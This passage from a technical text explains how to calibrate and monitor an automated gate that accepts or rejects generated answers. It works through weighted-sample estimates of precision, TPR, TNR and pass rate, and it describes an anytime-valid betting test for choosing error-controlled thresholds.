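2. Draw separate random samples of accepted and rejected answers, with no more than one per problem.
3. Have people grade them without seeing the score or the gate's decision.
4. Weight each sample by the number of answers it represents, then estimate precision, TPR, TNR and the pass rate.
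5. For a sample of retries, grade both the old and the new answer to update R and D.
6. Recalibrate if the estimates move beyond limits set in advance, and whenever the generator, prompt or source of problems changes.

Suppose the gate accepts 7,000 of 10,000 answers in a week. Graders check 200 accepted answers and find 10 wrong, then check 200 rejected answers and find 80 right. Precision is about 95%, although the 95% upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers is about 8%. Scaling the samples up to the full week gives 6,650 right and 350 wrong answers among those accepted, and 1,200 right and 1,800 wrong among those rejected. The estimated pass rate is 78.5%, the TPR 85% and the TNR 84%. Pooling the 400 labels without weights would give a pass rate of 67.5%, because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the week's output.

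If precision falls while TPR and TNR stay the same, the generator is probably getting more problems wrong, and adjusting the threshold for the new pass rate may be enough. If TNR falls, the errors have become harder to catch, and the gate may need a better verifier.

Repeated checks create a statistical problem. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use a test that remains valid however often someone looks at it. It works like a series of bets that a threshold is safe. The test starts with a value of 1 and, after each answer that passes the threshold, multiplies it by

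- 1 + λα if the answer is right;
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it is wrong.

Here α is the error limit and λ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is at or above α, the value does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A value of 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, reaching 20 takes 122 right answers in a row. The largest possible bet would get there in only 59, the same number the 3/n rule requires, but a single error would reduce the value to zero.

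Their system tests 15 thresholds this way, with a stricter requirement for each, and uses the most permissive one that passes. An automatic checker labels every answer, including those the system withholds, so the guarantee covers only the mistakes that this checker can detect. Kotte tried a similar monitor, also with every output labelled, on the 16 transfers where static thresholds had mostly failed. The monitor never exceeded the error limit, and on easier data it still released 65% to 97% of outputs. Labelling a weekly sample takes much less work than labelling everything, but the gate could accept many wrong answers before the next sample reveals a change.
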